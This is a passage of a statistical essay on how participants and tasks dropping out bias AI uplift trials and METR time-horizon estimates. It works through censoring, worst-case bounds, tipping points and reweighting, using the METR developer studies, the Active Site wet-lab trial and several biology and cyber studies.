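In the ten-per-arm example, analysts who censor the four people who gave up estimate AI's advantage in finishing rates at 13 percentage points, while analysts who count them as failures estimate it at 20. The two groups are partly asking different questions, but they may also disagree about whether people who give up would have needed longer than people who stay. If people who give up would have needed longer, their stopping is informative, meaning that it is evidence about the completion time we never saw. Censoring assumes that stopping is not informative.

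### Why the recorded times can't settle it

Three control participants quit, at hours 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If they had the same prospects as everyone still working, 51% of the arm would have finished by hour eight if nobody had quit. That figure would have been 40% if all three were hopelessly stuck, and 70% if each was minutes from success. The trial's records are identical in all three cases because they don't show when the three would have finished. A trial with 10,000 people per arm would have the same problem.

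The assumption of independent censoring also fits any set of recorded times. An analyst can take the rates at which people finished and quit, and simulate participants whose finishing and quitting times are unrelated. The simulated records will follow the same pattern as the real ones, however strongly the real finishing and quitting times were linked, so a good fit is no evidence for the assumption.

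Other information can be evidence against the assumption that people who quit were typical of those still working. If the people who quit had lower scores on a test before the trial, or had made no progress for an hour, they probably weren't typical. But finding no such difference doesn't prove the assumption, since the two groups may have differed in something nobody measured.

### Which way the bias runs

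If strugglers quit first, censoring makes an arm look better than it would have been, because it credits them with average prospects. The error in the estimated share finishing is

bias in one arm = share who quit × (chance of finishing that censoring gives them − their true chance).

If none of the four quitters would have finished, the error is 11 points without AI (0.3 × 36%) and four points with it (0.1 × 40%), so the estimated uplift is about seven points too low.

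If the most capable people leave first, perhaps because they are bored or have better-paid work elsewhere, the error is in the opposite direction. If they leave mainly from the control arm, censoring exaggerates uplift.

Equal quitting rates don't guarantee a fair comparison either. For example, ten people might quit in each arm, but those without AI might quit because they are stuck and those with AI because they are bored.

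Uplift trials are especially vulnerable to unequal quitting because participants usually know which arm they are in. A drug trial can give its control group a convincing placebo, but Paskov and colleagues report that hiding the assignment is often infeasible in uplift trials because using the AI is central to the task. Participants who expected an assistant and didn't get one may be discouraged from the start.

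### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

The best-documented evidence on who leaves uplift trials, and why, comes from METR's work with open-source developers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI, and paid the developers $150 an hour.

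The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

That estimate includes only completed issues. Developers had committed to finishing everything assigned to them, but they left seven AI-forbidden issues and six AI-allowed ones undone. They also deliberately dropped another 24. Eleven of these turned out to be too hard, five were no longer relevant, and somebody else had implemented three.

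The 11 hard issues are a clear case of informative stopping, since they would probably have taken unusually long. If most of them were AI-forbidden, leaving them out made work without AI look too fast and exaggerated the slowdown. Becker and colleagues report why issues were dropped but not how the 24 were split between the two conditions. After asking developers about the dropped issues and reviewing them by hand, they concluded that the assigned condition wasn't the reason the issues were dropped.

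They also checked the 13 other unfinished issues by looking only at developers who had no unfinished issues of this kind. The slowdown was 21%, close to the main result. This check is useful because selection can bias the result much less when developers finish everything. Among developers with no unfinished AI-forbidden issues, the slowdown was 42%, though with so few developers the difference may be noise.

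Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. This is a little worrying because the gap could mean that they dropped more of the AI-forbidden work. But it may mean nothing, since a fair coin would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and the researchers had assigned 25 early issues by a different method.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial's results were unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI.

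Some developers declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told the researchers that they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Some developers were also less likely to complete a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI on it, and one completed none of those tasks.

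Withheld and abandoned tasks cause different problems. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Doing all ten takes 20 hours with AI and 56 without, so AI saves 64% of the time.

- If she withholds the two long tasks, the trial fairly compares the remaining eight and finds that AI saves nothing. The randomisation worked, but the result leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most.
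- If she submits all ten, and one long task lands in each condition, she completes five two-hour tasks with AI. Without AI she completes four and abandons the fifth. The finished tasks again show no saving, but now the two groups of tasks aren't comparable.

Treating the task as censored wouldn't fix the second comparison. If she abandoned the 20-hour task after one hour, the analyst would assume it would have taken as long as her other tasks that were unfinished at that point, all of which took two hours.

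The second trial covered more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut completion time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate the true benefit, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected the most from AI. The size of the error is hard to judge, because pay had fallen to $50 an hour, which probably also put people off, and because developers can be quite wrong about how much time AI will save, as METR found in its first trial. METR also didn't explain how its estimates treated tasks that developers started but didn't finish.

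METR considered several new designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would make it harder for them to avoid individual tasks because AI is forbidden, but more people might refuse to take part.

Another way to avoid refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The researchers could compare progress without anyone having to finish the task.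 However, the result measures uplift over an older model rather than over working without AI.

### What practitioners say about attrition

Interviewers for the RAND study asked researchers how many participants had dropped out of their trials. Paskov and colleagues don't report the answers, but they describe several ways researchers try to keep participants or correct for losing them. Some recruit a more carefully chosen group, accepting a smaller or less representative sample in return for better retention. Others reweight the results afterwards.

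Practitioners talked more about compliance, especially control participants who secretly use AI. This is closely related to quitting, since someone stuck without AI can cheat instead of leaving. Paying for success may keep people working, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Some researchers monitor the control group and remove anyone who cheats. This creates non-finishers in the control arm only, and they are likely to be people who were struggling. Measures that prevent cheating, such as restricted laptops or blocked websites, avoid this problem. Researchers can also let participants admit to cheating after the study without penalty, but excluding their data would create the same problem.

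### Trying the extremes

An analyst who doesn't know what quitters would have done can calculate the result under the most extreme possibilities. For the four people who gave up in the example, these are:

| If nobody had given up | Control finishing by hour 8 | AI finishing by hour 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case for AI: only the AI quitter would have finished | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
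| Worst case for AI: only the control quitters would have finished | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

To bound the effect of AI on average time up to the deadline, we can assume that people who quit would have finished immediately after they stopped, or that they would not have finished by hour eight. Across these extremes, the effect ranges from saving 33 minutes per person to adding 63.

These ranges need no assumption about quitters, but they are wide, and the worst case is far-fetched because it requires everyone who gave up without AI to have been capable of finishing. A milder assumption, that quitters would have finished at no higher a rate than the people still working, puts the control share between 40% and 51% and the AI share between 60% and 64%. AI's advantage is then between 9 and 24 percentage points. These figures leave out sampling error, which is large with ten people per arm.

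Assuming extreme values for missing data is more informative when little is missing. In METR's first trial, 27 completed issues had not gone through code review by the end, so Becker and colleagues didn't know how much time developers would spend on revisions. They normally filled in the average for each condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. As a test, they assumed an hour of revisions in one condition and none in the other, and then the reverse. They still found slowdowns with AI, of 14% and 23%.

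### How different would quitters have to be?

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst looks for the assumption at which the conclusion changes, so that readers can judge whether that assumption is plausible. The analyst starts from the censored estimate, multiplies the quitters' assumed finishing rate by a factor, and recalculates the result, trying other factors until the conclusion changes.

| Quitters' finishing rate, relative to people still working | Control finishing | AI finishing | AI's effect on average time |
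|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40% | 60% | Saves 18 minutes |
| Half | 46% | 62% | Saves 8 minutes |
| Same | 51% | 64% | Costs 1 minute |
| Double | 59% | 67% | Costs 16 minutes |

The conclusion that more people finish with AI is hard to overturn. If the AI quitter was typical of those still working, the control quitters would have to finish at about 2.7 times the normal rate to erase the difference, which is hard to believe of people who had given up. The conclusion about time is much easier to overturn. The estimated effect of AI changes from adding time to saving it once the quitters' rate is about 7% below that of people still working.

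The same approach works for METR's first trial. Its 19% slowdown is roughly a ratio of geometric means, so the missing AI-forbidden issues would cancel it if they took r times as long as finished issues with similar forecasts, where

r = 1.19^(all AI-forbidden issues / missing AI-forbidden issues).

With seven missing out of 117, r is about 18. If all 24 deliberately dropped issues had also been AI-forbidden, 31 out of 141 would be missing, and r would be only 2.2. Both figures assume that unfinished AI-allowed issues would have taken a typical time. The 13 issues left undone therefore probably don't matter much to the direction of the result, but the other 24 could, so it is worth publishing how many of them were AI-forbidden. Statistical significance is easier to lose. If the seven issues had taken about 1.4 times as long as similar finished ones, the confidence interval would have reached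 zero.

### Giving more weight to people like those who quit

Ordinary censoring shifts a quitter's statistical weight to everyone still working. If researchers know something about the quitter, they can use inverse-probability-of-censoring weights to shift that weight to the remaining participants who resemble her instead.

Suppose everyone in the example took a coding test beforehand, and each arm has five high scorers and five low scorers. In the control arm, the four finishers and one person still working at hour eight scored high. The three who gave up and the other two still working scored low.

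1. For each score group, estimate the chance of not having quit by each time. No high scorer quit, so theirs is always 1. For low scorers it falls to 4/5 after hour 2.5, 3/5 after hour 3.5 and 2/5 after hour 4.5.
2. Weight each person still working by one divided by that chance. By hour five, each of the two remaining low scorers counts as 2.5 people.
3. Recalculate the Kaplan–Meier curve with the weighted counts. Just before hour five, two high scorers and two low scorers are working, with a total weight of 2 + 5 = 7. One high scorer finishes, so the curve falls by a seventh instead of a quarter.

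The estimated share finishing falls from 51% to 40% because low scorers who never finished now stand in for the quitters. Suppose that in the AI arm, the late finishers at hours six and seven, the one quitter and two people still working scored low. The same method then gives 65% for that arm, and the gap between the arms grows from 13 points to 25.

In a real trial, researchers would estimate the chance of quitting with a regression on several characteristics, including progress during the task. They would still have to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics had the same prospects of finishing whether they quit or stayed. That assumption could be wrong, because a low scorer who quit may have been more stuck than one who stayed.

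The method also works only if some similar people remain. Here two people stand in for five, so their results strongly affect the estimate. The METR developer who completed none of the AI-forbidden tasks left no finished ones to give more weight to.

### Paying some quitters to continue

Researchers can also find out what some quitters would have done by randomly choosing some of the participants who give up and offering them extra pay to continue until the original deadline. Because the choice is random, the results of those who continue can represent the rest.

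With 100 people per arm in the same example, 30 give up without AI and ten give up with it. The researchers pay ten of the 30 control quitters to continue, and two finish. Each paid quitter represents three, so about six of the 30 would have finished, which brings the whole arm to 46%. In the AI arm, the researchers pay five of the ten quitters and one finishes, so about two of the ten would have finished, which brings that arm to 62%. The estimated uplift is 16 points. Two finishers out of ten is weak evidence, though, and that uncertainty alone means the control figure could be anywhere from 41% to 57%.

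The result describes what people would do if someone paid them to continue, which may be more useful to an employer than to a study of highly motivated attackers. The researchers should keep the offer secret beforehand, or participants may quit to get it. If many of those chosen refuse the offer, the people who accept may again be unusual.

### What a study needs to record

At a minimum, researchers should record each participant's arm, when she stopped, and how far she had got, and ask her why she stopped and how much longer she thought she needed. Participants may give a polite excuse, so the time since they last made progress is a useful check on their answers.

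Before the trial, researchers also need to collect information that predicts completion time. METR's forecasts are a good example, because developers made them before learning whether they could use AI. Comparing the forecasts for finished and abandoned issues shows whether people dropped the issues they expected to take a long time. Where participants choose their own tasks, researchers should ask them to list every task they considered, including those they withheld.

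Reports should give the number of people who left each arm, separated by reason. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which isn't an uplift study, shows how little space this takes. In its second experiment, 7.9% of the control group dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the two groups given different kinds of warning. The researchers tested whether the rates differed, and repeated their main analysis without the group with the most dropouts. Comparing dropout rates can reveal unequal dropout, but not whether different kinds of people left each group.

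Evaluators should report rule-breaking alongside the other reasons participants stopped. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that evaluators describe what they did to prevent non-compliance. They should also report how many people they removed from each arm for breaking the rules, and how far those people had got in the task.

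## Does the choice change the verdict of human uplift trials?

In the ten-per-arm example, almost any change of method alters the result, because the arms are small and many people quit. Real trials may be less sensitive. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a good way to check this, because it reports completion rates, medians, restricted mean survival times and log-rank tests for the same people.

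### One trial, two rules for people who leave

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results show no sign that AI raised the completion rate (one-sided P = 0.759).

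The completion analysis counts people who left without succeeding as failures, while the time analysis treats their times as censored. If this choice matters much in practice, the results of the two analyses should differ.

### Cell culture under each method

They do seem to disagree on cell culture, the core task at which most people succeeded.

| Comparison | Internet only | With AI | P value as reported | Two-sided P value |
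|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 (one-sided) | about 0.10 |
| Succeeded, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 (one-sided) | about 0.05 |
| Median time, with log-rank test | 45 days | 31 days | 0.012 (one-sided) | about 0.02 |
| RMST up to day 53 | 39.3 days | 33.3 days | 0.02 (two-sided) | 0.02 |

By the usual 0.05 standard, AI made people significantly faster but didn't significantly raise the share who succeeded. The reported P values aren't directly comparable, though. The completion and log-rank tests are one-sided: they test only whether AI helps, which roughly halves the P value when the result favors AI. The RMST comparison is two-sided, as is its 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 11.1 days saved. The last column makes all four comparable.

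The time analyses still give stronger evidence, but the completion result only just misses significance. The researchers originally registered a comparison of two proportions, which in its simplest form gives a one-sided P value of 0.04. Before learning who had AI, they switched to Fisher's exact test because too few people had succeeded for the original test to be reliable. That is a good reason to switch tests for the core sequence, which had nine successes, but 95 people succeeded at cell culture. One more success in the AI arm would also have lowered the Fisher P value to about 0.04.

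The effect sizes are more informative, and they agree. The RMSTs and completion rates imply that people who succeeded took about 24 days with AI and 28 without, so a comparison of finishers alone would also favour AI. Of the six days saved on average, about 3.7 come from more people succeeding and 2.3 from people succeeding sooner. These figures are approximate because censoring people who left assumes that some of them would have succeeded, and the calculation ignores those extra successes.

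The number of tests is a better reason for caution than the choice of method. The researchers tested five tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect on any task and the results were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would still be more than one in five. The researchers had also labelled the time analyses as exploratory in advance. So the cell culture result is suggestive evidence that AI helped, whichever method is used.

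### How much could the people who left matter?

Twelve people in the internet arm and 13 in the AI arm left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues describe all 25 as non-completers in the main analysis, but the published counts imply that four of them, two in each arm, succeeded at cell culture and were counted as successes. The results of the other 21, ten in the internet arm and 11 in the AI arm, depend on the rule for non-completers.

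For the completion rate, the worst case for AI is that all ten people who left the internet arm would have succeeded if they had stayed, and none of the 11 who left the AI arm would have. The rates would then be 68% without AI and 69% with it, so this far-fetched assumption would nearly erase AI's advantage but not turn it into a disadvantage.

The possible effect on RMST also has a limit. Counting someone as unfinished for the whole trial, instead of censoring her, changes the average most if she left on the first day. The largest possible change in an arm is therefore

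share who left without succeeding × (deadline − RMST).

This comes to 11/77 × (53.2 − 33.3), or 2.8 days, with AI and 10/76 × (53.2 − 39.3), or 1.8 days, without it. If all 21 had left on day one, counting them as failures would shrink the saving from 6.0 days to 5.0. If the standard error stayed about the same, the two-sided P value would be close to 0.05.

Most of the 25 people who weren't regular attenders can't have left that early. Participants attended 37 sessions on average and regular attenders 38.9, which implies that the other 25 averaged about 27. Because the published averages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 24 to 30. Two people in the AI arm did withdraw within 48 hours, without using the models. Censoring gives those two the average prospects of their arm, but two people out of 77 can't change the average much.

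Looking only at regular attenders has the same weakness as looking only at finishers, because attendance could depend on whether people had AI. Here it hardly did, as 84% of people without AI attended regularly and 83% of people with it did. If AI never made anybody attend more, Lee's trimming method would remove less than one person from the internet arm, and the effect on people who would attend regularly with or without AI would be between 16 and 18 percentage points.

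The verdict on cell culture barely depends on how participants who left are handled, mainly because few did. The researchers paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. These payments probably protected the result more than any statistical method could have.

### When almost nobody finishes

For the core sequence, RMST was 51.9 days without AI and 52.0 with it, out of a possible 53.0. The difference is 0.1 days, with a 95% interval from 1.3 days saved to 1.5 days added. The interval is narrow mainly because about 94% of people didn't finish, which keeps RMST close to its ceiling with or without AI, so the result shouldn't be read as a precise finding of no effect.

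Without AI, people had an average of 1.1 days to spare. A saving of 1.3 days, at the edge of the interval, would raise that to 2.4 days, more than double. The interval for the ratio of completion rates is similarly wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Neither method rules out that AI doubled people's chances.

RMST would also make some alarming results look small. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives a 15-percentage-point increase as an example of what a future trial might find. That increase would lower RMST by about two and a half days if the extra people succeeded at the same pace as the five in the internet arm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.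 By the same calculation, five times as many successes would lower RMST by about four days, or 8%.

Median completion times can't be compared, because neither arm came near 50% completion. Among the nine people who succeeded, those with AI took roughly 34 days and those without took roughly 37. AI therefore looks slightly harmful by completion rate, neutral by RMST and slightly helpful by finishers' times. Nine successes are too few for any of these differences to mean much, since "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", as Active Site writes.

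The researchers had planned for far more successes. Their pilot simulations suggested completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues fitted a model, chosen after the trial, that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes 1, or no effect. The raw completion rates give a ratio of 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it draws on tasks where AI seemed to help, so how much to trust it depends on whether success at those tasks is good evidence about the full sequence.

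### A warm-up task on which the time analyses disagree

Before the core tasks, participants had to learn to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. In the AI arm, 82% eventually met the full standard, in a median of two days, compared with 78% in the internet arm, in a median of three days. The log-rank test gives a one-sided P value of 0.016. RMST was 11.3 days with AI and 14.5 without. However, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10.2 days saved to 3.7 days added, and the two-sided P value is 0.36.

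Both analyses censor leavers in the same way here, so censoring doesn't explain why they disagree. The log-rank result reflects the first few days, when most of the successes happened and AI users were ahead. RMST depends mainly on people who never succeeded, because each of them can contribute as many as 53 days. If all of them were counted as unfinished until the end, they would account for roughly 12 of the internet arm's 14.5 days, so saving the typical person a day would change RMST very little.

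People who failed the warm-up also had less reason to keep trying than the 53-day figure suggests. On the second day, the researchers introduced a lower standard for moving on, and anyone who hadn't met it by day ten could move on anyway. Some people recorded as unfinished on day 53 may have stopped trying because they had other things to do. Because the warm-up was meant to get people started, I would put more weight on the first ten days than on the full eight weeks.

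### Tasks done in parallel

The trial measured time in calendar days since a task became available, not hours spent on it. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt and work on several at once. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time to completion as a proxy for how efficiently people got through the whole programme rather than how fast they were at one task. Someone who put off cell culture for a week to work on cloning looks a week slower at cell culture.

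Access to later tasks also depended on earlier ones. Participants had to pass the lower warm-up standard or spend ten days trying before they could start cell culture, so AI users may have gained some of their six days during the warm-up. They then had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and this requirement excluded 45% of the internet arm and 31% of the AI arm.

Overall, 18% of the AI arm and 12% of the internet arm succeeded at virus production. Among those who had succeeded at cell culture, the rates were 26% (14 of 53) and 21% (9 of 42). If the internet arm had kept its 21% rate but matched the AI arm's success at cell culture, about 15% of it would have succeeded at virus production. By this rough calculation, nearly half of AI's six-point advantage came from more people succeeding at cell culture. The 26% and 21% aren't a randomised comparison, however, because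 AI may have changed who succeeded at that step.

### Counting steps instead of successes

Most participants failed most tasks, so the researchers also split the last four tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning, which 16% completed with AI and 18% without.

The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has normally completed the first four, so one early lead can be counted several times. The researchers' model avoids this by using only the furthest step each person reached. Its estimated probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96% for each task. These estimates consistently favour AI but aren't conclusive for any one task.

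Partial measures can also mislead about final success. In molecular cloning, AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Timing the first request would therefore have shown uplift that had disappeared by the next step. In virus production, 14 AI users met the final standard but only 10 reached the "milestone" meant to capture partial progress, so success didn't require reaching the milestone.

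### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

A study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio measured accuracy instead of completion time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They asked participants for their best guess at regular intervals and scored it, so even participants who were stuck received a score.

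Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. By either measure, the effect is far larger than in the laboratory trial, though answering questions about biology is a different task from doing laboratory work.

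Scoring people at fixed times doesn't remove the influence of the deadline. On most of the question sets, AI users' scores improved as they worked, while the scores of people without AI hardly changed, so stopping earlier would have produced a smaller uplift. On one long virology task, AI users' scores instead fell slightly over time, and the final averages were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without, a difference small enough to be chance.

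Time limits also affect the study's comparison with experts. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of four question sets, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. If the novices had longer, some of their advantage may be due to the extra time.

The study's design has other limits. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants who did computing tasks, but the ten who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI. Most of those ten were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to quit or to push themselves.

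### A pilot with ten people

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, is far too small to be conclusive, but it lists every participant's results. Five participants had only the internet, and five others had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model. Each had up to two attempts at a three-day laboratory task.

After the first attempt, one person had finished without AI and three with it. After the second, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A final laboratory test failed to confirm the result for one finisher in each group, leaving two confirmed successes without AI and three with it. A study that timed people until they believed they had finished would have counted two false successes.

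The daily records also allow a comparison that the researchers didn't make. Each group spent 18 person-days on the task, which works out to nine days per confirmed success without AI and six with it. Finishers, confirmed or not, took an average of 3.7 days without AI and 3.5 with it, so timing finishers alone would have hidden most of the difference.

The AI group did better under every method, but it had only one more confirmed success. Even the larger gap after the first attempt, three successes against one, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which changes what not finishing means in this pilot. The help kept people going who might otherwise have quit, and it may have helped the group without AI more if they got stuck more often.

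### Trials of hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research institute RAND to run a cyberattack trial similar in size to Active Site's. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI on three simulated attacks, each made up of several challenges. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

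The trial's speed results cover only people who completed a challenge. Novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but again neither difference was statistically significant. The novice figure is more vulnerable to selection bias. If 20% of novices would finish without AI and AI raised that by 18 percentage points, 38% would finish with AI, and nearly half of them would not have finished without it. Depending on how fast those people were, the 2.2 figure could understate or overstate how much AI speeds up people who would have finished anyway.

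AI helped novices most on the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If motivation was part of it, censoring people who gave up would hide some of the uplift.

Such results can date quickly. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with simple instructions, whereas human participants had struggled for up to eight hours with 2025 chatbots. The agent was more than eight times as fast as anyone still stuck at hour eight, but the exact ratio is unknown. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the researchers ran the agent themselves. Still, if nearly everyone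 with AI can finish, most of the missing completion times will be in the control arm.

Competitions have more participants than trials but provide weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 73% of teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Those figures exclude teams that registered but attempted nothing. Including them lowers the rates to about 56% and 33%, and the gap from 27 points to 23. The AI teams did better by either measure, but teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

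### What the studies report

Two of these five studies publish enough for someone else to redo the timing.

| Study | How it treats people who didn't succeed | Could others redo the timing? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Failures in completion rates, censored in times | Approximately, from the published curves and the numbers still at risk |
| Los Alamos pilot | Lists each person's result by day and attempt | Yes, to the nearest day |
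| Zhang and colleagues | Scores their best guesses | Only with each person's score at each interval |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Leaves them out of the speed comparison | Not from the headline results |
| Hacking contest | Counts teams that tried and failed, drops those that never tried | No, only the completion rates |

Trials of coding tools are also mixed. The Copilot trial reports enough data to check for selection, but the finished tasks in METR's second developer trial aren't enough to correct its results.

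Readers can sometimes calculate RMST from published averages, as in the SkillLens study, where one person in each group didn't finish. Counting both at the 40-minute limit reduces the advantage of SkillLens only from 7.5 minutes to 6.8.

Consistent reporting will matter more if researchers repeat these trials. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months, partly because four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. If one trial censors people who leave and the next counts them as failures, or if the deadline moves from eight weeks to four, a change in measured uplift could come from the method instead of the models.

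## Does the choice change task lengths and AI time horizons?

Unlike an uplift trial, a time horizon compares an AI agent working alone with people who attempted the same tasks earlier. It is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate should succeed about half the time at tasks that take people two hours, however quickly the agent works.

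Task lengths come from timed human attempts, called human baselines. METR, which introduced the time horizon measure, counts an AI agent's failed runs against the agent but usually discards people's failed attempts. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the tasks are longer than their rated lengths, and the time horizons understate what AI agents can do.

### From human times to a horizon

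METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* justifies using the geometric mean because human baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary mean does.

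Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With β = 1 and a two-hour horizon, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

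The formula treats t as known exactly, so it doesn't distinguish a task that four people finished in about two hours from one that a single person finished in two hours while three others failed.

### How many human attempts failed?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives two different totals for the attempts that produced its 286 successes. The main text gives 558 attempts on RE-Bench and HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. An appendix gives about 460 attempts on HCAST. The success rate is 51% by the first count and 62% by the second.

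RE-Bench attempts might account for the extra hundred or so, but only if METR counted none of them as successes, since both places give the same number of successes. Some of the discarded attempts weren't ordinary failures, because METR also removed people who had used forbidden AI tools. Roughly 40% to 50% of the attempts therefore gave METR no time it could use.

Failure was much rarer on the shortest tasks. METR's own staff made 249 attempts at single-step tasks that take up to about 30 seconds, and 236 of the attempts succeeded. Any correction for failed attempts will therefore increase the estimated length of long tasks much more than that of short ones.

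### Why METR leaves failures out

METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others who tried it. METR wanted times from successful attempts, but the scheme gave anyone who was stuck a reason to guess, or to quit for a task that would pay better. METR also had too few attempts at each task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time.

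Whether it is right to drop these attempts depends on what a task's length is supposed to measure. METR wants to know how long a person with the relevant expertise would take. If a machine learning specialist fails at a cybersecurity task, that is little evidence of how long a cybersecurity specialist would need. But if a qualified person quits because she can see that the task will take all day, that is good evidence that the task is long. METR's pay scheme encouraged people to quit in such cases.

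METR acknowledges that using only successful attempts makes the ratings too short. It thinks this bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of people succeed, and may lead it to underestimate both what AI models can do and how fast they are improving.

### One task with two successes and two failures

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 4 hours, and two fail, after 3 and 8 hours. METR would rate the task at 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(2 × 4).

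The simplest way to include the failures is to treat them as censored times and assume a constant hazard, meaning that anyone still working is equally likely to finish in any given minute. The estimated hazard is the number of successes divided by the total hours worked:

2 / (2 + 4 + 3 + 8) = 2/17 per hour.

The average completion time is then 17/2, or 8.5 hours, which is also the number of hours worked per success. The median is 8.5 × ln 2, or 5.9 hours.

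Comparing 8.5 hours with METR's 2.8 hours exaggerates the effect of the failures, because 8.5 is an ordinary mean and 2.8 is a geometric mean. Under a constant hazard, the geometric mean is about 56% of the ordinary mean, or 4.8 hours here. When both figures are geometric means, the task becomes 1.7 times as long rather than three times.

A constant hazard is also unrealistic for tasks that nobody could finish in the first few minutes. A log-normal fit avoids this and matches METR's view of how baseline times vary. It has two unknowns, the centre μ and the spread s of the logarithms of the completion times. The analyst chooses the values that make the observed results most likely:

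1. For each success, calculate the probability density of finishing at exactly that time.
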